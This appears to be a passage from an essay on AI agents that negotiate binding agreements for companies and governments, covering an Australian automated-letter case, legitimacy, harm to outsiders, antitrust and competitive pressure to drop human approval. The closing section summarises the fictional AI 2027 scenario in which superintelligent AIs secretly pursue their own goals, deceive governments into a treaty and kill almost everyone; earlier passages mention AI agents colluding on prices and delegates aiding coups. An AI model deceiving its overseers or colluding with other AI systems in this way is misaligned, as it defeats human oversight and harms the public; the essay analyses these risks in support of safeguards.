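The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a promise that software produced and no official had intended. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer discussed payment with both of them, then typed some details into a template. The software generated a letter, which the officer sent without reading.

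According to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest, if it was paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich's bank lent him money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time. In 2016 the tax office agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already cancelled the rest in the letter.

All three judges agreed that this was the letter's natural meaning, but two of them ruled against him. They held that a decision generally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he had no power to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make people less able to rely on official letters, but thought such cases would be rare.

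The third judge, Kerr, expected such cases to become more common, and wrote that the assumption that decisions involve human thought might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The officer had the necessary authority, was doing his job and had sent something that looked like a decision. Kerr thought the tax office should not be able to disown it because of what the officer had been thinking, any more than if he had signed a badly typed letter without checking it.

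Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018. The academic article *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to argue for a more flexible and modern interpretation of "decision".

The case concerned a statutory power and doesn't make automated agreements void in general. Pintarich also argued that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on an assurance he had relied on, but he raised these points too late. A company usually can't escape a private contract by showing that no employee thought about it, but the tax office won on almost exactly that ground.

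Anyone making a deal with a government's delegate should worry about this. Southland might stop its training runs, only for a Northland court to find that Northland's minister had never decided anything. International law would probably still hold Northland to the pause, but Southland would have to enforce it against a government whose own courts had ruled that it was not bound. Southland should therefore ask for a Northland statute under which the gate's signature counts as the minister's decision. Kerr cites an Australian law on business names that already treats a computer program's decisions as those of a public agency.

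### Whether people accept agreements made this way

Sales cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people's willingness to accept official decisions depends more on whether they think the procedure was fair than on whether they won. This suggests that Northland's citizens might accept pauses that no person approved, if they had a fair hearing when parliament wrote the mandate. But Sales also values having another person listen, which a negotiation between two delegates doesn't provide.

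No survey or experiment seems to have tested how people react when AI delegates bind them to an agreement that no human approved. The closest evidence is mixed. Few of the chip traders wanted to use the delegate again, but most of Walmart's suppliers preferred its chatbot to a human negotiator. The traders could have stayed out of the game, and the suppliers could refuse the terms. A family living on the truck route has no such choice, so these reactions are weak evidence of whether it would accept the result.

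### Harm to people outside the deal

Two principals can fully consent to an agreement that harms somebody else. If Alder and Birch delay their models by 12 days, a hospital waiting for Birch's model has to wait too. But many more people may benefit if the extra testing finds a dangerous fault. Whether the delay is legitimate depends largely on whether it does more good than harm, and a careful vote by both boards wouldn't make a harmful delay acceptable.

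Krier proposes giving outsiders their own agents. The agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and demand payment for a factory's extra emissions. A billionaire who wanted a public beach for a private party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access. This could help people who know about a deal, but not people the parties have hidden it from.

Forethought warns that coordination tools, especially confidential ones, could serve price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots, or help AI companies collude against everyone else. Human approval gives some protection because a cartel or a coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or tell the police. AI delegates that negotiate in private and make binding agreements immediately could do some of that work without involving anyone who might object.

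Forethought still favours building carefully chosen versions of these tools. It argues that the benefits are very large, that somebody will build the tools anyway, and that society could use them to coordinate against these same abuses. If somebody will build them anyway, that is a reason to start work on safeguards early, but not to speed up work on the most dangerous features, and Forethought is wary of speeding up all coordination technology. Confidential negotiation and immediate authority are most dangerous together, because outsiders then learn of an agreement only after it has taken effect, if at all.

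Competition law may also forbid some agreements between AI developers. A joint delay limits what customers can buy, even if its purpose is safety. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers about €2.9 billion for a cartel that covered the timing of new emissions technology as well as prices. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would endanger public safety. Regulators would have another reason to examine regular talks between Alder's and Birch's delegates, because AI agents have colluded on prices in experiments.

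The boards' approval would not make an illegal delay legal, but permission from a public authority might. A legislature could copy the coal scheme of 1940, in which an agency ruled on the companies' proposals. The agency could approve the framework and its range of delays in advance, just once, and then inspect the logs. Each delay could still take effect within seconds, and someone responsible to the public would have considered the customers' interests.

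### Competitors who stop asking

Competition may force even principals who want to keep human approval to give it up. Critch (2021) argues this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* through several invented stories about companies that automate their management. Companies with more automation complete deals faster, handle more of them and negotiate more creatively, so the rest must automate or fall behind. In one version, countries with strict rules also have to loosen them or lose importance. Eventually the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people, and the companies use up resources that humans need to survive.

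Critch's central claim is that this process doesn't depend on any particular company. If one keeps its human approvers, others take its place. To illustrate the pressure, suppose ten wholesalers compete for surplus stock worth £20,000 a year in total, which goes to whoever accepts first. Approval stops some bad deals, so it is worth £1,000 a year to each wholesaler after its costs.

If all ten keep approval, each wins a tenth of the stock and is £3,000 better off. A wholesaler that drops approval while the others keep it wins all the stock and is £20,000 better off. If the other nine have dropped it, the last one gets only the £1,000 from approval, but would get £2,000 by dropping it too. So all ten drop it, and each ends up with £2,000 instead of £3,000.

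This happens only if being fast wins enough business. Walmart's pilot negotiations took 11 days on average, so waiting a few hours for approval would hardly have mattered. The later steps in Critch's stories are also less certain than the first. A delegate that serves its company's owners can be as fast as one that doesn't, so automation alone doesn't turn companies against people. But it does remove one way for the owners to notice if that happens.

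A rule that applies to everyone can remove the pressure. If the law imposed a 24-hour veto window on all purchases of surplus stock, none of the ten wholesalers would lose business by using it. Such a law would work within one country, but another country could attract business by allowing immediate agreements. Governments might then need a treaty on how quickly delegates may bind the companies they represent.

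### A fictional treaty written by AIs

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, imagines a treaty that serves the AIs that negotiate it. In one of the story's two endings, the United States and China both depend on superintelligent AIs that secretly pursue their own goals. In 2029, after an arms race, the AIs suggest replacing themselves with a single successor that they say will want both countries to flourish. The governments agree, and international monitors watch the United States replace its old systems. But the successor's real goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

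These events are fiction, so they are no evidence that such a treaty is likely. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the cooperation between the rival AIs implausible because they are so unequal in power and would find it so hard to negotiate. The story is still a useful test of human approval, because people did approve this treaty, after debating it at length and insisting on verification. Their approval failed because they relied on the same AIs to propose the terms, help with the debate and design the replacement. The analysts in the farming trial depended on their agent in a similar but much milder way.

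According to the scenario, a similar treaty could work well if people first learned to control the goals of superintelligent AI. Both countries could then gradually replace their systems with an AI that always obeyed the treaty. If one country broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as its rival. Until people can reliably check an AI's goals, officials who approve an important agreement need advice from someone other than the delegates that negotiated it, such as their own experts or inspectors who don't depend on the same AI.
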